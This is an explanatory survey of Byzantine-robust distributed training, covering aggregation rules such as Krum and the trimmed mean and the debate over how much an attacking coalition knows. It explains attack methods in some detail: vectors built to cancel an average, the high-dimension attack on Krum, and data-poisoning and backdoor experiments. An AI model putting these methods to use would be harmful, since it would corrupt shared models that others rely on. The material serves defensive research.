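# How much a Byzantine coalition in distributed learning should be assumed to know and control

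## How distributed training works and what a Byzantine coalition is

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, called a worker, computes on its own share of the data, and a central server combines the results into a shared model. Companies do this inside data centres because the largest models are too big for any single machine. In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their data private and send only the updates they compute from it. Some projects let strangers take part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that volunteers trained over the internet, joining and leaving without anyone's approval. *Agora* (2026) describes another open run, in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter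 model over 40 days.

All these arrangements depend on messages from machines that may be broken or owned by an attacker. The study of training under these conditions takes its name from the Byzantine Generals Problem of 1982, in which generals besieging a city must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. Most theorems in the field show that the model still comes out nearly right if no more than a given number of workers misbehave. Each theorem relies on an assumption about what the misbehaving workers know and can do, and researchers disagree about how much to assume.

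### One round of training

A model is a long vector of d numbers, written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model fits the data, and the gradient of the loss is a vector pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore steps the opposite way, over and over. In distributed gradient descent, each step is a round:

1. The server sends the current model θₜ to all n workers.
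2. Each worker i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data, or on a random sample of it, and sends gᵢ back.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n vectors into one.
4. The server updates the model: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ·F(g₁, …, gₙ), where the learning rate γ sets the length of the step.

Most of the theory assumes a synchronous network, in which messages arrive within a known time, so the server can tell when a round is over. A worker therefore gains little by staying silent. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the server counts a missing vector as zero.

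Real systems vary this scheme. In training Covenant-72B, each participant took 30 local steps before sending a heavily compressed record of the changes to its copy of the model. Decentralised designs have no server, so every node both computes and combines updates. The four steps still apply, with "update" in place of "gradient".

### Byzantine workers and the coalition

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, for any reason. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network asynchrony, biased local data and outright attack as causes. Hardware faults are another. In silent data corruption, the subject of *TrainSDC* (2026), a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. Google's Gemini team estimated that such events could affect its training every week or two. Experiments in *LLM-PRISM* (2026) showed that this corruption,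 though often numerically small, can lead training to produce a noticeably different model while the training loss looks normal.

A broken chip has no plan, of course. But a guarantee that holds against the worst possible behaviour also holds against accidents, so theorists treat all the Byzantine workers as a coalition under the control of one adversary. Three letters describe the situation: n is the total number of workers, f is the largest number that may be Byzantine, and h = n − f is the number of honest workers, who follow the algorithm. The server may know f, perhaps from past failure rates, but it does not know which workers are Byzantine. (Data poisoning is a weaker attack, in which the corrupted workers follow the algorithm but train on data that the adversary altered in advance.)

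When some workers are Byzantine, the server aims for a model with low average loss over the honest workers, without knowing which workers are honest. It excludes the Byzantine workers from this average because they may have no meaningful loss to report. This goal is impossible in general when f is at least n/2, because the coalition can then pass for an honest group with different data, and the server has no honest majority to rely on. This is why f < n/2 is a standing assumption.

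### What one worker can do to an average

The usual aggregation rule is the average, F = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. Suppose the model has a single parameter and four honest workers send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, which sum to 4 and average 1. A fifth worker wants the server to compute −1, which would push the model in the wrong direction. If it knows the honest sum, it can send −9, making the total −5 and the average exactly −1.

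Nothing here depends on the numbers, or on equal weights. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can make any linear rule output any vector it likes. Take a rule of the form F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where the Vs are the workers' vectors and no weight λ is zero, and let U be the vector the Byzantine worker wants. If that worker is number n, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ.

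Substituting this into the rule cancels every term except U. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but it would first have to identify which worker to exclude.

The recipe contains the honest vectors, so the attack's precision depends on what the attacker knows about them. Suppose the fifth worker cannot see the other messages and guesses that the honest mean is 1.1. It then expects a sum of 4.4 and sends −9.4, and the server computes −1.08 instead of −1. In general, the attack misses its target by the error in the guessed mean, multiplied by h/n. Knowledge mainly improves precision here. Hiding the honest messages does not protect the average, because a worker with a poor guess can still wreck the training, and a worker with no idea at all can send minus one million.

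The weakness of both attacks is that −9 looks odd next to four numbers close to 1. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) point out in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* that such a large message is likely to give the attacker away. Robust aggregation rules exploit this weakness.

### Three robust rules

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which treats each of the d coordinates separately. In each coordinate, the server drops a fixed number f of the largest values and f of the smallest, then averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1, the server drops −9 and 1.2 from the five numbers above and gets 0.93.

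Krum outputs one of the workers' own vectors. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but found that two colluding workers can defeat that rule. One sends a vector so distant that it moves the centre of the whole group far away, and the other sends a vector at that new centre, which the rule then selects. Two independent faults would hardly ever produce this result, which is a good reason to model a coalition. Krum therefore ignores distant vectors. To score a vector, it finds the n − f − 2 others that lie closest, its neighbours, and adds up the squares of their distances from it. The vector with the lowest total becomes the output. Their proof that Krum is resilient requires 2f + 2 < n. With five workers and f = 1, each score counts two neighbours, and Krum outputs 1.0.

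*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) introduced smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA. The server takes every subset of n − f vectors and computes its covariance matrix, which records how the vectors spread around their mean. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix measures the spread in the direction where it is widest. SMEA outputs the average of the subset with the smallest such eigenvalue. In one dimension, this is the subset with the least variance, so in the example the server keeps the four honest values and gets 1.0. SMEA can require a great deal of computation, since with 100 workers and f = 20 there are more than 10²⁰ subsets to compare.

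### Measuring robustness

To compare such rules one needs a common measure. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the one now in general use, (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S),

where x̄ is the mean of the vectors in S. Read S as the honest workers. The output may then stray from the honest mean only in proportion to how much the honest vectors differ among themselves, and κ is the constant of proportion. The bound has to hold for every possible S because the server doesn't know which one is honest. The average fails the test for every finite κ, by the argument of the previous section.

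In the five-worker example, the honest variance is 0.02 and the trimmed mean differs from the honest average by 0.067, or 0.0044 when squared. The ratio of squared error to variance is therefore about 0.22, but κ must be large enough to bound this ratio in the worst case, not only in this example.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the definition, which replaces the total variance on the right with the largest eigenvalue of the honest covariance matrix. The total variance can be up to d times that eigenvalue, where d is the number of model parameters, so the difference can be large in a model with many parameters. SMEA meets the stricter definition with κ of order f/n, provided f is well below n/2.

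A convergence theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* shows why κ matters. It assumes that every honest worker computes its full gradient in each round, and that the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean is at most G². After T rounds with a suitable learning rate, the squared gradient of the honest loss at the final model is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. More training doesn't reduce the 4κG² term. If all honest workers hold the same data, G is zero and the coalition does no lasting harm in this setting. When their data differ, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·G².

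κ also has a lower bound of f/(n − 2f) for every rule, which is 1/3 when one of five workers is Byzantine. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule, and shows that κ* is at least 1 for Krum with five workers. In its example, the honest workers send 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the Byzantine worker sends 0, the same as two of the honest workers. Krum outputs 0, although the honest average is 0.5.

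The inequality in the definition holds for every list of vectors, including the list an all-knowing adversary would choose, so the definition needs no assumption about what the coalition knows. A guarantee that depends only on κ therefore holds against a coalition with full knowledge of the round, even if nobody designed it to. It does not establish whether a less informed coalition could find the damaging vectors.

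### What a coalition may know, and what it may do

Two lists keep the assumptions apart. A coalition may know some or all of the following:

- the aggregation rule, including any value of f built into it
- the objective, that is, the loss function that training minimises
- the distribution from which the honest workers' data come
- the honest data themselves
- the honest messages of the current round, before it chooses its own
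- the identities of the honest workers
- the random choices of the honest workers (which data they sample) and of the server (for instance, which messages it picks to combine).

An omniscient adversary normally means one that knows the algorithm, the data and every honest message before it acts. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) gives an unusually explicit definition, in which the adversary knows the number of machines, all the data, the programs that the workers and the server run, and even the server's random bits. At the other end, *XFED* (2026) describes an attacker with partial knowledge, which has access only to the clients it controls. It sees the shared model they receive, their data and their updates.

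The other list concerns action. A coalition may be able to:

- send any vector, which is what makes a worker Byzantine in the first place
- equivocate, meaning send different messages to different receivers in the same round (with a single server there is only one receiver, so this matters mainly in decentralised designs)
- delay the messages of honest workers
- forge messages, by altering an honest message or sending one in an honest worker's name
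- create identities, so that one attacker enters the system as many workers.

What an adversary knows is separate from what it can do. An adversary that could forge all four honest messages in the example would not need to know their original contents, and no aggregation rule could help. For this reason, even authors who assume the adversary knows everything limit what it can do. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) calls its adversary "omniscient but not omnipotent". This adversary knows which nodes are honest, can send conflicting messages to different nodes, and can delay messages, though not indefinitely. It cannot forge messages or create fake nodes.

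How much of the knowledge list a real attacker has depends partly on how the system is engineered. In the Covenant-72B run, participants uploaded their updates to online storage whose location every other participant could see, then downloaded the selected updates from it. Whether a peer could read the others' updates before committing its own would depend on timing. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system designed for hospitals in which participants commit to their updates before disclosing them, and small committees check the updates so that nobody needs to see the whole round. The paper distinguishes blind attacks, in which the adversary changes its own update without regard to anyone else's, from informed attacks, which place the false update inside the range that a defence accepts. A blind attack did almost as well as an informed one against the plain average. To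 get past a robust rule, a false update has to pass for an honest one, which may be much harder for an attacker who cannot see the honest updates.

A researcher proving a guarantee must decide which items on the two lists to grant the adversary. If they grant too few, the theorem may not cover an attack that someone can actually carry out. Granting too many rules out defences that depend on the coalition's ignorance. For example, a server that averages a random subset of the messages gains no protection against Chen and colleagues' adversary, which knows in advance which subset the server will draw.

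## The case for assuming that the coalition knows everything

The oldest answer is to assume that the coalition knows everything on the knowledge list. Researchers make this assumption because they want a theorem that holds whatever an attacker knows, not because they think real attackers see everything. In return, they accept a looser bound or a stricter condition on the training.

### From "full knowledge" to "omniscient but not omnipotent"

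The assumption came from distributed computing, where theorists had long assumed that a faulty machine could behave in the worst possible way. Blanchard and colleagues stated it in a single sentence in 2017. Their Byzantine workers have "full knowledge of the system", including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other workers propose, and they can collaborate. That sentence doesn't mention the server's random choices, but their server makes none because its rule is deterministic.

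In the same year, Chen and colleagues had federated learning in mind, where an attacker can reprogram a participant's phone and control it completely. They assumed that the coalition also knows all the data and the server's random bits.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) distinguishes an omniscient adversary from an omnipotent one. Its adversary has perfect knowledge of the system at every moment but can act only by submitting vectors through its own f workers. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, a later paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, uses the same phrase for a stronger adversary that can also delay honest messages. Two theorems about an "omniscient" adversary may therefore concern adversaries with different powers.

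Some recent papers assume a stronger adversary. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary know the true gradient, of which each honest worker computes only a noisy estimate, and treats "Byzantine" and "worst case" as the same thing. Others keep the 2017 wording almost unchanged. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes that attackers have full knowledge of the system and can collaborate, and cites Nancy Lynch's 1996 textbook on distributed algorithms for this assumption.

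| Source | Knowledge granted | Powers granted, beyond sending any vector |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | The whole system, including the aggregation rule and the other workers' vectors | Collaborate |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of machines, all data, all programs, the server's random bits | Collude; control different machines in each round |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues (*Hidden Vulnerability*) | Data and code of the server and every worker; everything sent over any channel | None |
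| El-Mhamdi and colleagues (*Jungle*) | Objective, algorithm, dataset, who is honest | Collude; send different messages to different nodes; delay messages |
| Mengoli and colleagues | Honest workers' gradients, the true gradient, present and past values of the objective | Coordinate their votes |

### Reasons for granting so much

The main reason to assume that the coalition knows everything is that a guarantee against such an adversary also covers one that knows less or guesses, as well as faulty hardware. The guarantee still holds if a log file leaks. Weaker assumptions often need a model of how attackers behave, and nobody has good grounds for one. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore average only over the honest workers' random sampling and consider the worst case for the Byzantine workers, as they think any safety-critical analysis should.

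A second argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. The same reasoning applies to aggregation rules, which researchers publish, often with code. A defence that works only while its rule is secret fails permanently once somebody discloses the rule. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024) relies on secrecy instead. Its server keeps a set of aggregation rules that outsiders cannot inspect and draws one at random in each round. Kerckhoffs's principle counts against relying on the secrecy of the set, which stays the same from round to round, but not against relying on the random draw, which works like a fresh key. The principle therefore supports assuming that the coalition knows the algorithm. Chen and colleagues go beyond it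 by assuming that the coalition also knows the random bits.

Insiders also learn a good deal just by taking part. A Byzantine worker receives the current model in each round like any other worker. If it knows the learning rate γ, it can recover the last aggregate exactly from two successive models, as F = (θₜ − θₜ₊₁)/γ. But this aggregate is a single vector, and it arrives a round late. Neither knowing the published rule nor taking part gives the coalition the individual honest messages of the current round. Assuming that it has them is a precaution, in case an attacker has tapped the network or can estimate what it doesn't see.

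The remaining argument is that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. El Mhamdi states in the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning* that an attack can prove that a system is vulnerable, but no experiment can prove that it is resilient. Krum, for example, was proved resilient in 2017, and in 2018 El Mhamdi and colleagues published an attack that ruins the model without contradicting the proof.

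The attack exploits the number of coordinates. Honest vectors disagree slightly in every coordinate, so the distance between them grows like √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Suppose a model has a million parameters and any two honest vectors differ by about 0.01 in each. The vectors are then about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 apart, and if there are many of them, each is about 10/√2 ≈ 7 from their average. A Byzantine vector can match that average everywhere except in one coordinate, where it is wrong by 7. Its distance to each honest vector is then about √(7² + 7²) ≈ 10, the same as the distance between two honest vectors. The adversary waits for the honest vectors, computes their average, and adds the largest error in one coordinate that the rule will still accept. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning*,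 El Mhamdi describes the honest workers' small disagreements as the attacker's budget.

Training still converges, as the theorem guarantees, but the loss of a neural network has many local minima, and the attack can leave the model in a bad one. A worst-case theorem covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but its guarantee applies only to the quantity it bounds. The same paper proposes a remedy, Bulyan, which runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors and then, in each coordinate, averages the n − 4f values closest to the median. This cuts the attacker's margin to the order of 1/√d, but it requires n ≥ 4f + 3.

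### Where omniscience enters the mathematics

The first formal definition in the field, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, contains the assumption in a single phrase. Blanchard and colleagues take honest vectors V that are independent draws with mean g, the true gradient. The coalition replaces f of the n inputs, in any positions, with random vectors B₁, …, B_f that are "possibly dependent" on the honest ones. A rule F is (α, f)-resilient, for an angle α below 90°, if two conditions hold:

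- ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0, so that the average output points to the same side as the true gradient and a small step against it reduces the loss.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the honest vectors' own moments, so that the output isn't too erratic for the convergence proof.

The phrase "possibly dependent" makes the adversary omniscient about the round. If the definition instead required the Bs to be independent of the Vs given the current model, it would describe a coalition that cannot see the honest messages.

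Chen and colleagues faced a further difficulty that a one-round definition does not capture. Their workers use the same stored data in every round, so a coalition that knows all the data could steer the model, over many rounds, towards parameters at which the honest gradients happen to be unusually misleading. The model would then depend on the data, and a bound that holds with high probability at a fixed model would not apply. They therefore proved that their aggregate is close to the true gradient at all relevant models simultaneously. Their server splits the workers' gradients into batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. For strongly convex losses (those shaped like a single bowl), the final error is at most of the order of √f times the best achievable without any faults. They add that a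 better algorithm or a finer analysis might remove the factor of √f.

The inequality that defines (f, κ)-robustness must hold for every list of n vectors and every subset of n − f of them. The definition therefore does not need to specify what the coalition knows, which workers belong to it, or how its vectors depend on the honest ones.

It follows that hiding information cannot break such a bound. Think of a strategy as a function from what the coalition sees to the f vectors it sends. A coalition that sees everything can ignore part of it, so every strategy open to a partly informed coalition is also open to a fully informed one. Hence, for any set of honest vectors,

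worst error with partial knowledge ≤ worst error with full knowledge ≤ κ · (honest variance),

where the error is the squared distance between the output and the honest average. Secrecy removes strategies and never adds one. It may make the first inequality strict, and then the bound is loose, which means that it overstates the harm. The argument does hold the algorithm fixed, however. A designer who could count on secrecy might choose a different algorithm with a better bound.

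The first inequality need not be strict. In the earlier example of a trimmed mean over five workers, the honest values run from 0.8 to 1.2 and average 1. The server gets 0.93 if the fifth worker sends anything below 0.8, 1.07 if it sends anything above 1.2, and a result in between otherwise. The output is therefore never more than 0.067 from the honest average, a squared error of about 0.0044. A worker that knows nothing can cause that error by sending minus one million, so omniscience does not increase the maximum damage in this case.

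Majority voting gives a similar result. In signSGD, the method that Mengoli and colleagues study, each worker sends only the sign of each coordinate of its gradient, and the server takes the majority. Earlier theory covered only adversaries that could not communicate with one another. Mengoli and colleagues show that an omniscient coalition's most damaging attack is to vote against the true sign in every coordinate. If an honest worker gets a sign right with probability p, the correct sign gets most of the votes on average when the Byzantine share of all workers is below 1 − 1/(2p). That limit is 37.5% for p = 0.8, but only 9% for p = 0.55, and p falls towards one half as the gradient shrinks near the end of training. The coalition needs to know the true sign for this attack, but seeing the honest votes does not help it, because it would vote the same way whatever they were.

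### Krum's theorem, step by step

For Krum the mathematics is harder, and the first theorem came with a demanding condition. Let σ be the typical noise in one coordinate of an honest vector, so that E‖V − g‖² = dσ² and √d·σ measures the noise in the whole vector. Blanchard and colleagues state that if 2f + 2 < n and η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖, then Krum is (α, f)-resilient, with sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ/‖g‖ and

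η(n, f)² = 2·( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ).

The proof bounds the distance between Krum's average output and g. With 20 workers, of which 4 are Byzantine, it runs as follows.

1. Krum scores each vector on its n − f − 2 = 14 nearest neighbours. At most 4 of these are Byzantine, so at least 10 are honest.
2. The proof compares Krum's output with the average of the output's honest neighbours, which stands in for g.
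3. Suppose the output is honest. Two independent honest vectors have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², so this case contributes at most 2dσ² for each honest worker that Krum might select.
4. Suppose the output is Byzantine. It won, so its score is no higher than that of any honest worker. An honest worker's score may include distances to Byzantine neighbours, which the coalition controls. But every worker has f + 1 = 5 non-neighbours, and only 4 workers are Byzantine, so at least one non-neighbour is honest, and it is at least as far away as any neighbour. The proof replaces each Byzantine distance with the distance to that honest worker. This case contributes at most 14.8dσ² for each Byzantine worker.
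5. Adding the contributions of 16 honest and 4 Byzantine workers gives 32 + 59.2 = 91.2, in units of dσ². The square root is η ≈ 9.55.

Step 4 holds whatever the coalition knows. A Byzantine vector may depend on the honest ones in any way, but Krum selects it only if it scores at least as well as they do, and their scores are bounded by distances between honest vectors. Step 2 is less secure. Which honest vectors count as neighbours depends on their values and on what the coalition sent, so the average of those neighbours need not have expectation g, although the proof assumes it does. A later argument avoids this step.

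The condition is hard to meet. With η = 9.55, the noise in an honest vector must be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Workers can reduce noise by averaging over more examples, since a batch of size b divides it by √b. If the noise from a single example is ten times the gradient's length, each worker needs more than 9,120 examples per round. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so no fixed batch size satisfies the condition throughout training, and the algorithm of El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore increases the batch size as training proceeds.

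### How much of Krum's price is due to omniscience

Most of the 9.55 comes from the proof. Krum selects one vector, but step 5 adds up the contributions of all twenty. Similarly, step 4 doesn't identify the distant honest worker, so it adds the distances to all 15 candidates.

Allouah and colleagues found a shorter argument for a variant of Krum that counts one more neighbour. It treats each list of vectors separately and averages over the noise only at the end. The winner's score is no higher than the average honest score, so the sum of squared distances from the winner to its n − f nearest vectors (counting itself) is at most 2(n − f) times the honest variance. At most f of those vectors are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f are honest. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the winner is therefore close to at least 12 of the 16 honest vectors, and so to the honest average. The argument gives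 κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 8 in this example.

Bareilles and colleagues tightened one inequality in this argument, which replaced the 6 with (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83 and the 8 with 7.77. This is a small gain for Krum, but applying the new bound to the old theorem gives a large one. The honest average has expectation g, and the expected honest variance is 15/16 of dσ², so the squared distance between Krum's average output and g is at most 7.77 × 15/16 × dσ² ≈ 7.29dσ². This replaces η = 9.55 with √7.29 ≈ 2.70. The noise can now reach 37% of the gradient's length, and the number of examples falls from 9,120 to about 730.

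The gap widens as the number of workers grows. With 200 workers, 40 of them Byzantine (still one-fifth), the original η rises to about 69, while the new figure is almost unchanged at 2.78. Both proofs assume that the coalition has full knowledge of the round, so that assumption explains none of the difference.

The smallest κ that works for Krum, κ*, is uncertain. For 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, an example in *Fixing by Mixing* shows that κ* is at least 1, and Bareilles and colleagues raised this lower bound to 1.29. In their example, nine honest workers send 1 and seven send 0, so the honest average is 0.56. The four Byzantine workers send 0, which makes 0 the more common value, and Krum outputs it. The squared error is 1.29 times the variance of the honest values.

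This example also gives a rough idea of how much the coalition gains from knowledge. If the four Byzantine workers had sent random, distant vectors instead, Krum would have output 1 and the ratio would have been 0.78. That part of the ratio arises because Krum chooses a single vector when the honest ones disagree. The rest, about 0.51, depends on the coalition joining the smaller honest group, which it would do half the time if it chose a group by coin toss. The example doesn't settle how much knowledge can help, since a worse list may exist, with a ratio anywhere up to the bound of 7.77.

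Krum loses accuracy even without an effective attack. In a review that NIPS (2017), a leading machine-learning conference, published with the Krum paper, one reviewer objected that Krum was far less accurate than plain averaging when no worker was Byzantine, and became useful only when a third of them were. The reviewer voted against the paper. MultiKrum, which Krum's inventors suggested as an extension, reduces this loss by averaging the m vectors with the best scores. Practitioners tend to prefer it, but it had no robustness proof until Bareilles and colleagues supplied one in 2026. Their bounds on κ*, with m = n − f for MultiKrum, work out as follows.

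| Workers, Byzantine workers | Krum | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 4 | 1.29 to 7.77 | 1.33 to 4.43 |
| 100, 10 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |

The ranges overlap, so the bounds do not yet prove that MultiKrum is the more robust of the two in either case. The upper bound for MultiKrum is also still loose. It equals 1 when f = 0, even though the rule is then the plain average of honest vectors and makes no error.

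Changing the algorithm improves the guarantee more than a better proof does. Allouah and colleagues add a step before aggregation called nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself. When f is well below n/2, Krum alone has a κ of constant order, however small the Byzantine share. Mixing reduces this to the order of f/n against an equally well-informed adversary, and no rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

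No algorithm can do better than the lower bound of f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for 20 workers with 4 Byzantine. The proof supposes that the server receives sixteen 0s and four 1s. If the 1s are Byzantine, all the honest workers agree and the rule has to output 0. But if the 1s are honest and four of the 0s are Byzantine, the honest average is 0.25 and the output of 0 is wrong. The server cannot tell these cases apart. In the second case, the coalition only repeats the most common honest value, which it could often work out from its own data.

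## The case for assuming only what compromised workers can see

Other researchers think that assuming omniscience misstates the risk in real systems. They model a coalition that has only partial knowledge and cannot see honest workers' messages.

Malinovskii's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), calls guarantees against omniscient adversaries "overly pessimistic" and says they lead to extremely conservative learning rates. Malinovskii would like to see models in which attackers get their information late or have limited ability to collude, but leaves them to future work. Such a model would leave existing guarantees intact, but it might justify an algorithm that trains faster.

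### Why honest messages may come too late

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to doubt that attackers see the honest updates. A round has a fixed length, and the server ignores updates that miss the deadline. An attacker who builds a false update from the honest ones must wait for the slowest honest worker before computing and uploading it, and so may miss the deadline.

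This argument is good against assuming that the attacker sees every honest update, but weaker against assuming that it sees some. An attacker who can read the traffic could wait for only the first 20 of 50 updates and work from their average. The attacker must still be able to read the traffic, and how hard that is depends on the system. In the Covenant-72B run, participants can find one another's uploads, so timing may be the only protection. When phones send their updates straight to a company's server, other phones can't read them.

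### Which attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) had already made the realism argument in more detail in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They classify attackers by objective, knowledge and capability, and concentrate on those who want to make the model worse in general. They describe the attacker using four further choices.

| Choice | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
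|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | None | Sees it whenever the server selects a compromised worker |
| Knowledge of honest data | Only the data on compromised devices | The data of all workers |
| Access to devices | Can alter the training data | Can alter the update itself |
| Timing | Acts once, before training | Acts repeatedly and adapts |

They dismiss access to everyone's data as impractical, which leaves eight combinations of the other three choices. Two are impossible because an attacker who can alter updates has broken into the device and so can see the model. Three make little sense because an attacker who sees the model would not settle for altering data or for a single attempt. Another fails because an attacker who never sees the model has nothing to adapt to.

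That leaves two realistic attackers. The first poisons data once, without seeing the model. The second breaks into devices, sees the model and adapts its updates. This second attacker is the coalition with partial knowledge described above. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that both attackers know the aggregation rule, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

Even the second attacker sees the model only occasionally. In a system with millions of phones, the server selects a few dozen to a few thousand each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could compromise at most about 0.01% of the phones. At that rate, a server that selects 50 phones per round would include at least one compromised phone about once in 200 rounds. The coalition needs two successive models to recover the last aggregate, and it would receive both only about once in 40,000 rounds.

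The 0.01% figure is a judgement about cost. Google's Gboard keyboard has roughly a billion installations, and the leading attack papers had assumed that up to 25% of workers were compromised, which would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that a suitable phone costs about $25, so 0.01% of the phones would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost more than $6 billion, before paying anyone to run them. A corrupt insider at the app's maker could reach far more phones, but could probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

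These calculations don't apply to small systems. A fifth of the nodes in the Agora run is only 66 machines. Federated learning between banks or hospitals may have only ten workers, all taking part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there too, in this case because the attacker would have to break into a professionally run institution and stay inside, or persuade it to breach a contract.

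### What the experiments measured

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their estimates on three datasets, with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated workers, and the server drew 25 to 50 of them per round. They allowed 0.01% of workers to send false updates or 0.1% to train on poisoned data. Under plain averaging, accuracy on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, fell by 2 to 10 percentage points (the paper's introduction and results section give different figures). Under the trimmed mean, MultiKrum or norm-bounding, it fell by at most 1 point on any of the datasets. In norm-bounding, the simplest of these rules, the server shortens any update longer than a set limit and then averages as usual.

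The result for plain averaging is less reassuring than it looks, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measured damage by the drop in the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. Their attack on averaging sends an enormous vector that ruins the model the first time the server selects a compromised worker. If that happens after 200 rounds, the measure still counts the best accuracy from those rounds. A provider that kept old copies of the model could restore the best one, but averaging would still have failed to protect the model. In a harder test of the robust rules, which ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of workers sending false updates, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than 5 points.

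Chen, Zhao and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with a wider range of tasks, using six datasets that covered photographs, handwriting, film reviews, news articles, hospital records and shopping records. They simulated 100 workers and compromised between 1 and 10 of them. In each round, the server drew 10 of the 100 workers at random. It had no defence and used FedAvg, the standard method in federated learning, in which workers train locally for several steps and the server averages their changes, weighted by how much data each worker has.

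The published results cover six backdoor attacks, which train the model to misbehave on inputs that the attacker chooses, for instance those containing a hidden trigger. Chen, Zhao and colleagues averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of training, so that one lucky round would not count for much. In their "ideal" setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the "practical" setting the results varied a great deal:

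- On the hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs stayed effective throughout, while three others did much worse.
- On the shopping records, one attack succeeded at a single proportion of compromised workers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which would have given the attack away.
- On the photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded most of the time.

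The paper shows these changes in graphs and gives no overall figure for the fall. It concludes that idealised tests substantially overestimate the risk from poisoning.

### How much of the fall is due to ignorance

The coalition's inability to see honest updates cannot explain any of the fall in the 2026 study. Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue for assuming that attackers are few, are selected at random by the server and learn only from one another. But the two settings, as defined in the paper, do not differ in any of these respects. In the ideal setting, all workers have similar data, equal devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, their data differ, slow devices train for less time and some updates never arrive. Backdoor attacks also depend little on honest updates, because the attacker builds them from its own altered data. Honest updates matter more for attacks that aim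 to degrade the model. The framework includes such attacks, but the paper omits their results as incomplete.

*Back to the Drawing Board* doesn't isolate the effect of this kind of knowledge either. Its attackers have partial knowledge throughout, and its experiments differ from earlier ones mainly in how few attackers there are and how seldom the server selects them. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness they found to client sampling, the random selection of workers.

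They ran one clean test of how knowledge affects an attack, but the knowledge was of the model's architecture rather than of honest workers' updates. One of their data-poisoning attacks trains a stand-in for the shared model and relabels each example with the class to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. The attack did less damage when the attacker had to guess the architecture and guessed wrong. Measuring the value of seeing honest updates would require running the same attack twice, with the same compromised workers and the same random draws, and showing the attacker those updates in only one of the runs. The difference in damage might still be small, because a coalition can use its own clean data to estimate the updates it doesn't see.

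### What platforms use

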